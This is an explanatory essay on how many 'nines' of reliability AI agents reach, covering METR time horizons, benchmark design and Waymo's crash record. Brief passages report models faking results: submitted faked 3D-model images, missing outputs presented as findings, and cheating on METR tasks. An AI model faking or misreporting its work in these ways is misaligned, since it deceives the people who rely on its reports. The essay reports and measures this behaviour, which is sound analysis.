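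Testing for three nines on work of this kind would be expensive. The 240 projects are worth just over $144,000, or about $600 each, so 3,000 such projects would cost about $1.8 million before grading. Automatic grading would make this cheaper, but 新智元 reports that AI judges tried by the Center for AI Safety overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold and Claude Opus 4.8's about 2.5-fold. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted faked images of a 3D model, and a judge could discover this only by opening the model.

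OpenAI's GDPval benchmark has produced much higher numbers, partly because it measures something different. Experts from 44 occupations compare an AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. In the original 2025 results, the best model won or tied just under 48 percent of the time, and in December 2025 OpenAI reported 70.9 percent for GPT-5.2. These scores can't be converted into nines because they don't measure how often the work contains errors. Work that contains errors can still win, and work without any can lose, since a grader who has to pick between two equally good pieces will choose each half the time.

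The choice of tasks also affects the result. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) criticises GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy, arguing that AI's effects are concentrated in a few fields. GDPx covers fields such as law, finance, cybersecurity and chip design, where errors can have serious consequences. It has 206 tasks, so a perfect score would rule out only failure rates above about 1.5 percent.

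The ORGWorld benchmark comes closer to the conditions of unattended office work. It puts an agent through a simulated nine-hour workday with 15 simulated colleagues and a company handbook of 29 documents. The agent passes only if it completes every duty and does nothing the rules prohibit. According to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 passed 69.6 percent of 56 such days, Gemini 4 Carbon passed 55.4 percent, and 13 of the 18 models passed fewer than 20 percent. If days are independent, an agent with the top score would pass all five days of a work week about one time in six. With only 56 days tested, though, that agent's true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57 to 80 percent.

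Epoch AI tested models on the work of its own staff. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics, researching data centres and planning experiments. Each model had about as much context as a new employee would and one attempt per task, with no human help. Epoch scored the results against the requirements its employees have to meet, and considered a task fit to automate only if a model met all of them. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. In November Epoch tested six models again, this time including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-scoring models on its index of overall capability. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the employee standard.

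A model can meet 65 percent of the requirements and still rarely pass, because a pass requires meeting all of them. If a task had ten independent requirements and a model had a 65 percent chance of meeting each, it would meet all ten only about once in 74 attempts. Real requirements are neither independent nor equally hard, and Hong and colleagues warn that the models may have earned most of their points on the easier ones.

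One of the failures was the kind that matters most for unattended work. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models. A manager who read only the conclusions would have had no reason to suspect the set-up, so this could easily have been a silent failure, an error that nothing in the process flags when it happens.

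Epoch's average also leaves out basic chart-making, which Hong and colleagues removed from the test because Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable chart at the first attempt most of the time. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If testers keep removing the tasks that models have mastered, the average will understate progress. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) found that AI had been improving continuously across a broad range of work, based on more than 60,000 ratings by experienced workers of over 6,000 text-based tasks. If that continues, more tasks should be partly automated as chart-making was, beginning with those where an acceptable result most of the time is good enough.

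## Whether each additional nine takes as long as the last

The argument's third premise is that each further nine takes as much work, or as much time, as the last. The most widely cited trend data on AI agents come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models. It measures the length of the tasks an agent can complete at a fixed success rate, rather than the number of nines, and has found that this length doubles every few months. Converting that trend into a time per nine requires assuming how quickly an agent's success rate rises as tasks get shorter, and different assumptions give very different answers.

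### How METR measures time horizons

A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an agent completes with a given probability. An agent with a 50 percent horizon of two hours has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. The agent usually works several times faster than the person.

Version 1.1 of the test suite, which METR (2026) released in January 2026, has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from about one second of human work to more than 20 hours. METR pays experienced professionals to do most of the tasks against the clock and relies on expert estimates for the rest. Each agent attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR then fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

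*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the 50 percent horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Statisticians call this curve log-logistic. Once METR has estimated *h* and *β* for an agent, the formula gives a horizon for any success rate. METR publishes the horizons for 50 and 80 percent. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page, lists the values in METR's data file for version 1.1 as of October 2026.

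| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

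The largest values are very uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon runs from 5 to 61 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that last at least eight hours. Estimates can also depend on how cheating is counted. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model METR tested in June 2026, had a 50 percent horizon of about 11 hours if runs in which it cheated counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR regarded neither figure as a sound measurement.

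The growth rate is better established, though it depends on the period. METR estimates that the 50 percent horizon doubled about every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, every 131 days when measured from 2023, and every 89 days when measured from 2024. In METR's original study, the 80 percent horizon doubled at almost exactly the same rate as the 50 percent one.

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR explains why it does not publish a 99 percent horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time people on. A few broken tasks or a different choice of method could also change the result a great deal. METR still expects the true horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50 and 80 percent horizons have done so.

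That expectation is reasonable, but the evidence behind it covers little of the range that matters for high-stakes work. METR's two horizons are set at 50 and 80 percent success, or 0.3 and 0.7 nines, so they are less than half a nine apart and both fall below the first nine (90 percent). Any estimate of the time needed to go from 99 to 99.9 percent extrapolates well beyond them.

### From a constant hazard to a declining one

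The first widely discussed estimate of the time per nine came from the philosopher Toby Ord in May 2025. Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that its chance of failing in the next minute of a task, given no failure so far, is always the same. Minutes here are minutes of human working time. Radioactive atoms decay in this way, and an agent's 50 percent horizon is then its half-life. The chance of completing a task of length *t* is

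*p* = (½)^(*t*/*h*)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, just as doubling the number of independent steps would. The horizon at success rate *p* is *h* × ln(*p*)/ln(½), where *h* is the 50 percent horizon. The 80 percent horizon is about a third of the 50 percent one, the 90 percent horizon about a seventh, and the 99 percent horizon about one seventieth. Each further nine divides the horizon by about ten, because a task a tenth as long has a tenth as many chances to fail.

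An agent's half-life therefore has to grow tenfold for the agent to gain a nine on tasks of a fixed length. That takes about 3.3 doublings, or about two years at one doubling every seven months. Ord calculated that agents would reach 99 percent on tasks of a given length about four years after they reached 50 percent, and 99.9 percent about two years later. Growth has been faster since then. Metavert puts it at roughly tenfold a year since 2024, which would cut the time per nine to about one year.

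Ord's model fitted METR's original data about as well as METR's own curve while using one number per agent instead of two, and it explained why the 50 and 80 percent horizons grew together. But it predicts that the 50 percent horizon is about three times the 80 percent one, and the ratio is higher for every AI model in the table above.

Early in 2026 the researcher Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying survival times that allows the hazard rate to change as a task goes on:

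*p* = exp(−(*t*/*λ*)ᵏ)

The scale *λ* stretches the whole curve, and the shape *k* sets how the hazard changes. At *k* = 1 the hazard is constant, and below 1 it declines. Ord explains in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that Hamilton found *k* below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, compared with about 0.37 for the people who did the same tasks. Ord accepted the result in February 2026 and withdrew the claim that the hazard is constant.

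A declining hazard makes high reliability harder to reach, even though an agent that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. If two agents have the same 50 percent horizon, the one whose hazard declines has more of its failures near the start, where they affect even short tasks. When failures are rare, the failure rate on the Weibull curve is approximately (*t*/*λ*)ᵏ, so cutting it tenfold requires a task shorter by a factor of 10^(1/*k*), or about 46 when *k* = 0.6. If *k* stays the same, gaining a nine on tasks of a fixed length therefore requires the horizon to grow about 46-fold, which takes about 1.7 years at tenfold annual growth.

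| Basis for the growth rate | Doubling time | Growth per year | Time per nine, constant hazard | Time per nine, *k* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 1.8 years | 3.0 years |
| METR, since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 1.2 years | 2.0 years |
| Metavert's round figure | 110 days | 10-fold | 1.0 year | 1.7 years |
| METR, since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 0.8 years | 1.3 years |

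These estimates assume that *k* stays constant while *λ* grows. According to Ord, newer models in Hamilton's results had much larger values of *λ* but similar values of *k*. If developers found a way to raise *k* without reducing the 50 percent horizon, nines would arrive sooner than estimated in the table.

The reason the hazard declines is unclear. Perhaps an agent that gets through the early part of a task has understood it and is unlikely to go wrong later. But a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern, as Ord pointed out in 2025. Suppose half the tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have one of ten hours. About 28 percent of runs fail in the first hour. By the eleventh hour, nearly all the surviving runs are on the easier tasks, and only about 7 percent of those runs fail in that hour, even though the hazard on each task is constant.

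METR's data contain a good deal of this mixing. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A firm that wants to automate one particular job needs the success rate for that job, which could be much higher or lower than the average over all such tasks.

### The 99 percent horizon of Claude Opus 4.6

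The estimate of Opus 4.6's 99 percent horizon depends heavily on the choice of curve. Its 50 percent horizon is 12 hours and its 80 percent horizon is about 70 minutes, so shortening the task by a factor of 10.3 raises the odds of success from 1:1 to 4:1. On METR's log-logistic curve, every further shortening by that factor multiplies the odds by four again. Reaching odds of 99:1 from the 50 percent horizon takes about 3.3 such steps, which shorten the task by a factor of roughly 2,270 and put the 99 percent horizon at 19 seconds.

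A Weibull curve through the measured 50 and 80 percent horizons has a shape parameter of about 0.49 and gives a 99 percent horizon of 7 seconds. Ord's constant-hazard curve gives about 10 minutes, but it uses only the 50 percent horizon. Its 80 percent horizon is almost four hours, more than three times the measured one.

| Curve | 99% horizon | 99.9% horizon | Years until the 99% horizon reaches one hour, at tenfold annual growth |
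|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 10 minutes | 1 minute | 0.8 |
| Log-logistic | 19 seconds | 0.4 seconds | 2.3 |
| Weibull | 7 seconds | 0.06 seconds | 2.7 |
| Log-logistic, with the 80% horizon doubled | 3 minutes | 12 seconds | 1.3 |

The last row reflects doubts about the 80 percent figure. METR tried about ten other ways of fitting success rates, and some raised the 80 percent horizon of recent models by up to 100 percent. The main reason is that agents occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial for them. The log-logistic curve assigns almost no probability to such failures, so fitting a few of them makes the whole curve shallower, which lowers the 80 percent horizon and raises the 50 percent one. In one test, METR counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as a pass for Opus 4.6. Its 80 percent horizon nearly doubled, but its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even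 though the assumed results were better than the real ones.

Errors in the human times distort the curve in the same direction. METR estimates that correcting for them could lower Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon to between seven and eight hours and raise its 80 percent horizon slightly, to 76 minutes, but it warns that this correction is very uncertain. The ratio between the two horizons would then be about six, similar to the ratio for the other models. The unusually wide gap for Opus 4.6 is therefore only weak evidence that its reliability has fallen behind its peak ability.

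Statistical fit does not settle which curve to use. Ord reports that the log-logistic curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull in Hamilton's analysis, and METR found that both predicted held-out tasks about equally well. The two curves can still give very different 99 percent horizons. In one case Ord cites, the Weibull's was a twentieth of the log-logistic's. Ord slightly favours the Weibull as the more plausible mechanism but calls 99 percent horizons "deeply uncertain".

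Another of METR's alternatives multiplies every predicted success rate by 0.995, so that an agent fails at least one task in 200 however short the task is. METR took the idea from research on people, who fail between one in 200 and one in 100 trivial tasks. This version also predicted held-out tasks about as well as the original. If it were right, the agent could not reach 99.9 percent reliability on tasks of any length, and longer horizons would not help. Further nines would require lowering the minimum failure rate, and METR's trend doesn't measure how fast that is happening.

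The results for people are another reason for caution about the far end of these curves. METR's human testers succeeded at about 50 percent of tasks that take an hour and a half. Combined with Hamilton's shape of 0.37, that puts the human 99 percent horizon at less than a tenth of a second, which would mean that skilled professionals can do almost nothing with 99 percent reliability. More plausibly, the testers differed in skill and lacked context that employees have, and some tasks did not suit them. The same may be true of agents, so a 99 percent horizon of 19 seconds does not show that Opus 4.6 fails one in a hundred of every kind of 19-second job.

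Human time may also be a poor measure of difficulty for short tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. In the new estimates, difficulty for AI barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and rises steadily elsewhere. Extending a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. If the pattern holds at high success rates, a 99 percent horizon could stay below two minutes for some time and then jump to half an hour with little further improvement in the model.

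These changes of method affect the pace of growth much less than they affect the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human times through METR's whole analysis, and the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every variation. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time could still be biased if METR assigned stronger testers to harder tasks, and the public data are not enough to check whether it did.

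Exponential growth also makes the choice of curve matter less for dates. The 99 percent horizons in the table's first three rows differ by a factor of almost 90, but they would reach one hour within about two years of each other. So METR's data are consistent with gaining a nine every one to three years on tasks like those in its suite, if the growth continues and there is no floor. They do not show that any nine above the first has arrived on that schedule, because nobody has measured the higher nines.

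### Whether the 50 percent horizon misleads

In 2026, a dispute developed over how much the horizons reveal about real work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes engineers and businesspeople sharing METR's chart, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called the chart "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs."

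Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such extrapolations with figures that OpenAI and Google released about work inside their own companies. METR has not measured many of the newest models, so Naam estimated their horizons from their scores on Epoch AI's index of overall capability. At 80 percent success, the estimates were 33 times the horizon that OpenAI found for the same models on its internal work, and 41 times Google's. An estimate for the best models of September 2026 was 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's central figure of about 12 minutes at the same success rate.

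OpenAI's results look far more impressive at a lower success rate. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), which draws on OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of internal research tasks that take people two to four hours. If both figures describe the same body of work, the 50 percent horizon is a couple of hours and the 80 percent horizon is a tenth of that or less. Results also varied widely by task, with the agents handling 79 percent of checks on training runs but failing 75 percent of complex coding tasks in inference, the software that runs trained models. Someone who knew only the 50 percent horizon would badly overestimate how much of this work an agent could do unattended.

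METR's defenders can answer that METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate an eight-hour job. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and its human completion times are closer to those of a new contractor than to those of an employee who knows the project. It has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the work as a whole. In June 2026, after Claude Mythos 5 had solved some software tasks that no earlier public model could, METR (2026) still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

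Naam's comparison has weaknesses too. It tests an extrapolation from a capability index rather than METR's measurements, and critics have objected that some of the companies' internal tasks may be impossible. That objection matters more at high success rates. If 15 percent of tasks cannot be done by anyone as specified, an agent that completes 90 percent of the others succeeds on only 76.5 percent overall and has no 80 percent horizon. If even 2 percent are impossible, no agent can reach 99 percent reliability. A firm would still need some way to deal with impossible tasks, but failures on them are little evidence of how reliable the agent is on work that can be done.

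The time each nine takes depends more on how fast horizons grow than on how much shorter they are on real work than on the benchmark. If horizons on real work are 33 times shorter but grow tenfold a year, real work lags the benchmark by about a year and a half, and each nine takes as long as it does on the benchmark. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, though the horizons differ in length. However, Naam argues that OpenAI's internal 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. Four months of data from one company is weak evidence. If that slower growth persisted, each nine on real work would take proportionally longer than METR's trend suggests.

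Supporters of METR's trend can point to forecasts that proved too cautious. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest 50 percent horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, up from five for its predecessor. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) concluded that the forecast was much too conservative. Cotra did not take the 12 hours literally, because METR's task suite had too few hard tasks left to separate strong models from very strong ones.

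Both sides may be right about different kinds of work. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration around 2024 in several measures of AI ability, but cautioned that it may not extend to tasks whose results are hard to check. Developers can train models by trial and error on tasks that a program can grade, such as coding and mathematics, and most benchmarks with long histories consist of such tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found continued exponential gains in some abilities but weaker performance on tasks requiring judgment. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.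 High-stakes work such as medical or legal advice often lacks a quick automatic check, so METR's trend is probably a better guide to reliability in software than in those fields.

### Work per nine and time per nine

If each nine took the same number of months, that would not support Karpathy's rule that each nine takes the same amount of work, because AI companies have been rapidly adding computing power, data and staff. Suppose the total effort going into AI grows fourfold a year. If a nine takes 1.7 years, each nine takes about ten times as much effort as the one before, which matches the engineers' folklore that The Technium reports. Under constant hazard, with a nine every year, each nine would take four times as much effort as the one before. In both cases, the time per nine stays steady only because the effort keeps growing, and progress would slow if companies could no longer afford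 to expand.

AI systems may supply part of the extra effort. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's contribution to research. Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If reliability also improved twice as fast, a nine that used to take 1.7 years would take about ten months.

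In machine learning, there is also reason to expect each additional nine to require more training data than the last. In many tasks, a model's error rate is proportional to *D*^(−*α*), where *D* is the amount of training data. With an exponent *α* of 0.3, ten times as much data only halves the error. Adding one nine, which means cutting the error to a tenth, takes 10^(1/0.3), or about 2,150 times as much data, and adding two takes about 4.6 million times as much. With an exponent of 0.5, one nine would take 100 times as much. Nines can still arrive at regular intervals if the amount of data grows exponentially. With an exponent of 0.3 and tenfold growth in data each year, one would arrive every 3.3 years until the data ran out.

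Part of the effort of adding a nine comes from collecting examples at random. As a model improves, a growing share of the new examples are cases it already handles correctly. Suppose a mistake arises once in 10,000 cases and 100 examples are enough to correct it. Finding those 100 at random takes about a million cases, or ten million if the mistake is ten times rarer. A developer who can search for or construct cases the model gets wrong avoids most of that work, but it is hard to find kinds of mistakes that nobody has thought to look for.

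Training by trial and error can also reduce error faster than the curve predicts, because the model generates its own attempts and a grader picks out the failures to learn from. This requires a grader that is more reliable than the model. If the grader accepts 1 percent of wrong answers, training may reward the very errors that a system needs to eliminate to reach its third or fourth nine. Better algorithms can also help, by reducing error at every amount of data or by making the curve steeper.

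Extra computation when the system is in use follows a different rule. In the voting scheme that Meyerson and colleagues used on the Towers of Hanoi, if each sample is right 90 percent of the time, requiring the winning answer to lead by one more vote cuts the error rate about ninefold. Each nine therefore requires roughly one more vote of lead, which is close to Karpathy's constant work per nine. But if the model gives the same wrong answer every time on one task in 1,000, voting cannot take it past three nines, and further progress again depends on finding those tasks and correcting the errors.

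## Self-driving cars as the precedent

The argument began with driving, and driving is still the high-stakes job where AI has gone furthest from demonstration to unattended work. Its record is also unusually public, because a US federal order requires companies to report their crashes. The record shows how long one industry took to get from a good demonstration to human-level safety, and whether being safer than the average driver was then enough.

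### From a perfect drive to a public service

In the interview with Patel, Karpathy traced the first demonstrations to 1986, when a truck at Carnegie Mellon University drove itself on roads. In 1995 a later Carnegie Mellon vehicle crossed the United States and steered itself for 98.2 percent of the 2,849 miles, while the people on board worked the accelerator and brakes. That is 1.7 nines by distance. A person had to steer for the other 50 miles or so.

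Around 2014, a friend took Karpathy around Palo Alto in an early car from Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo. The drive was perfect, and Karpathy thought the product was very close. Waymo did not open a driverless service to the general public until October 2020, in Phoenix.

One perfect drive is very weak evidence that a self-driving car is safe. By the rule of three, a 20-mile drive without a failure rules out only failure rates above about one in seven miles. Human drivers in the cities where Waymo operates have a crash with injuries about once every 265,000 miles. A car that had such crashes a thousand times as often would still complete 93 percent of its 20-mile drives without one.

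Executives underestimated how long self-driving cars would take, too. Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, predicted in 2012 that ordinary people would be using them within five years. In 2016 Ford promised a car without a steering wheel for ride-hailing services by 2021. That same year, Musk said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 he said more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020. None of this happened on time. Waymo announced in 2018 that it would add up to 20,000 electric Jaguars in the early 2020s, enough for about a million trips a day. In February 2026 it had 3,000 vehicles and gave just over 400,000 rides a week, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026).

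Once the service worked, though, it grew quickly. Waymo's cars had driven 7.1 million miles without a driver by October 2023 and 56.7 million by January 2025. By June 2026 the total was 271.3 million, according to Waymo's published safety data, so it had doubled about every six months. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports from state data that the company completed 1.53 million driverless rides in California alone in September 2026. A forecast based on the number of driverless rides in the 2010s would have predicted almost none of this growth, and one based on the demonstrations would have predicted it ten years too early.

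Waymo's main American rival, the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, did not survive. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it found that the company had misrepresented the accident. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide, and General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024. Cruise had driven about five million miles without a driver. That was enough to show that its cars could handle ordinary traffic, but not that they could recognize a rare collision in which pulling over, usually the right response, would do serious harm.

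Other companies also run driverless cars. Baidu, the largest operator in China, said it was giving 250,000 fully driverless rides a week at the end of October 2025. Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat of each car, and began running some cars without one in January 2026. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, points out that the driving system Tesla sells to the public as Full Self-Driving still needed constant human supervision in early 2026. Outsiders can examine Waymo's safety record in more detail than any other company's. David Zuby, chief research officer of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, has urged other companies to publish their records in the same way.

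### Why disengagement rates mislead

Before driverless cars had driven enough to have a meaningful crash record, outsiders often judged them by their disengagements. A disengagement is when the software hands control to the test driver, or the driver takes over because the technology failed or safety required it. California makes companies that test self-driving cars report their disengagements every year. Waymo's reports give roughly the following rates.

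| Reporting year | Miles per disengagement | Nines per mile |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,200 | 3.1 |
| 2016 | 5,100 | 3.7 |
| 2017 | 5,600 | 3.7 |
| 2018 | 11,000 | 4.0 |
| 2019 | 13,000 | 4.1 |
| 2020 | 30,000 | 4.5 |
| 2021 | 8,000 | 3.9 |
| 2022 | 17,000 | 4.2 |
| 2023 | 17,000 | 4.2 |

Waymo's measured reliability rose by 1.4 nines in five years, then fell by more than half a nine in 2021. The cars probably hadn't got worse. Waymo was testing much more that year, and more of it on San Francisco's crowded streets, where a test driver has more reasons to take over. A company could improve its figure by testing only on easy roads.

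Companies also decide for themselves which takeovers to count. Baidu reported a disengagement every 206 miles in 2018 and every 18,050 miles in 2019, a gain of 1.9 nines in a year, but the second figure came from only six disengagements. For 2022 Cruise reported about one disengagement per 96,000 miles, a rate more than five times better than Waymo's, and it lost its permits the following year. A disengagement does not mean that the car would have crashed, since a cautious driver usually takes over well before anyone can know. Disengagement rates are therefore a poor basis for estimating how long it takes to gain a nine, in driving or in anything else.

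### Waymo's crash rate in nines

Crashes are a better measure, and by 2026 Waymo's cars had driven enough miles to be compared with human drivers on all but the rarest kinds of crash. The table converts Waymo's published crash rates through June 2026 into nines.

| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo, nines per mile | Humans, nines per mile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
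| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 6.2 | 5.4 |
| An airbag deploying in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 6.5 | 5.8 |
| A serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 8.0 | 6.7 |

Waymo's cars and human drivers both exceed five nines per mile for injury crashes, but the cars are about three quarters of a nine better, which means 82 percent fewer such crashes. They also have 95 percent fewer serious crashes, though that figure is based on a small count. The published figures imply about three serious crashes for Waymo, against 58 for average human drivers over the same distance. With so few crashes, Waymo's true rate could be nearly three times the observed one, which would still be about 85 percent below the human rate.

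The number of nines is lower per ride than per mile. In February 2026 Waymo's cars drove about ten miles per ride, which works out to roughly one injury crash in 150,000 rides, or 5.2 nines, compared with 4.4 for human drivers over the same distance. The whole fleet was driving more than four million miles a week, so the same rate meant two or three injury crashes every week, enough that a company can easily beat the human baseline and still be in the news often.

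Waymo builds the human benchmark from police crash records and estimates of the distance people drive in the same cities. It keeps only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways. It then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most, because each mile is more dangerous in a busy centre than in a quiet suburb. Both the benchmark and Waymo's own figures count every vehicle in a crash, regardless of who was at fault.

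Several of these choices affect the size of the gap. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to the police, and Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without that correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction would be 74 percent. Waymo does not correct the airbag and serious-injury benchmarks this way, which if anything makes human drivers look safer than they are.

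San Francisco also strongly influences the overall result. The human benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix, and the city and its surroundings account for more than half of the crashes the benchmark predicts. In the other four areas combined, Waymo's cars had about 73 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The benchmark averages over all drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones, so it does not show how Waymo compares with a sober professional.

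Another adjustment counts only the miles driven with a passenger. Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars are empty for nearly half of the miles they drive in California, so someone who takes a robotaxi instead of driving their own car may cause almost twice as many miles of driving. Waymo's injury rate would be about 1.3 per million miles with a passenger, around 65 percent below the human rate. Taxis with human drivers also cover many miles empty, so the adjustment matters only when a robotaxi replaces a private car.

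None of these adjustments comes close to removing the gap. Waymo publishes the comparison itself and has an obvious interest in the result, but it uses crash reports that it must file with NHTSA and lists which ones it counted so that others can repeat the analysis. Its cars also have fewer crashes of the kinds that a careful driver can prevent. They were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where the benchmark predicts 404, and in 88 rear-end injury crashes, where it predicts 169. Rear-end crashes now make up almost half of Waymo's total. If most of these are other cars hitting Waymo's, better software can prevent only some of them, and further nines will be harder to get for a reason that has little to do with AI.

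### How many miles it takes to prove safety

Deaths are much rarer than injuries. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to prove that they kill fewer people than human drivers. The American road death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing with 95 percent confidence that self-driving cars are at least that safe takes 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

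That is the easiest case, since it assumes no deaths. Kalra and Paddock estimated that if the cars' true death rate were 20 percent below that of human drivers, the same fleet would need to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years, to show that they were safer. They concluded that companies could not prove the cars safe by test driving before selling them, and that regulators would have to accept some uncertainty or find other kinds of evidence.

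Waymo got around the problem by carrying paying passengers while it was still gathering the evidence. Its 271.3 million miles almost exactly match the distance in Kalra and Paddock's easiest case, which assumes no deaths, but Waymo's miles were not free of deaths. In January 2025, for example, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, killing a person in another car. If a crash like that counts, one death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles.

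A large improvement is far easier to prove than a small one. If driverless cars had 80 percent fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, then by the same kind of calculation, 580 million miles would give a better than four in five chance of showing that they were safer, and Waymo could drive that far within a year or two. The figure of 11 billion miles applies to a system that is only slightly better than people. Likewise, a firm that waits for an AI to beat its staff by a wide margin will need much less evidence than one that wants to switch as soon as the AI matches them.

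### Closed lanes, school buses and hand signals

In November 2026 California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, although the company could show 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers on city streets. The trouble had begun on two days in April, when six cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking off closed lanes where work was going on. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or put too much weight on avoiding some other hazard on the freeway.

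Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips in May and recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles. The new version recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also had its remote staff give more help when a car entered one. It began returning to freeways on 25 June, and *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) described the return as still under way in late July.

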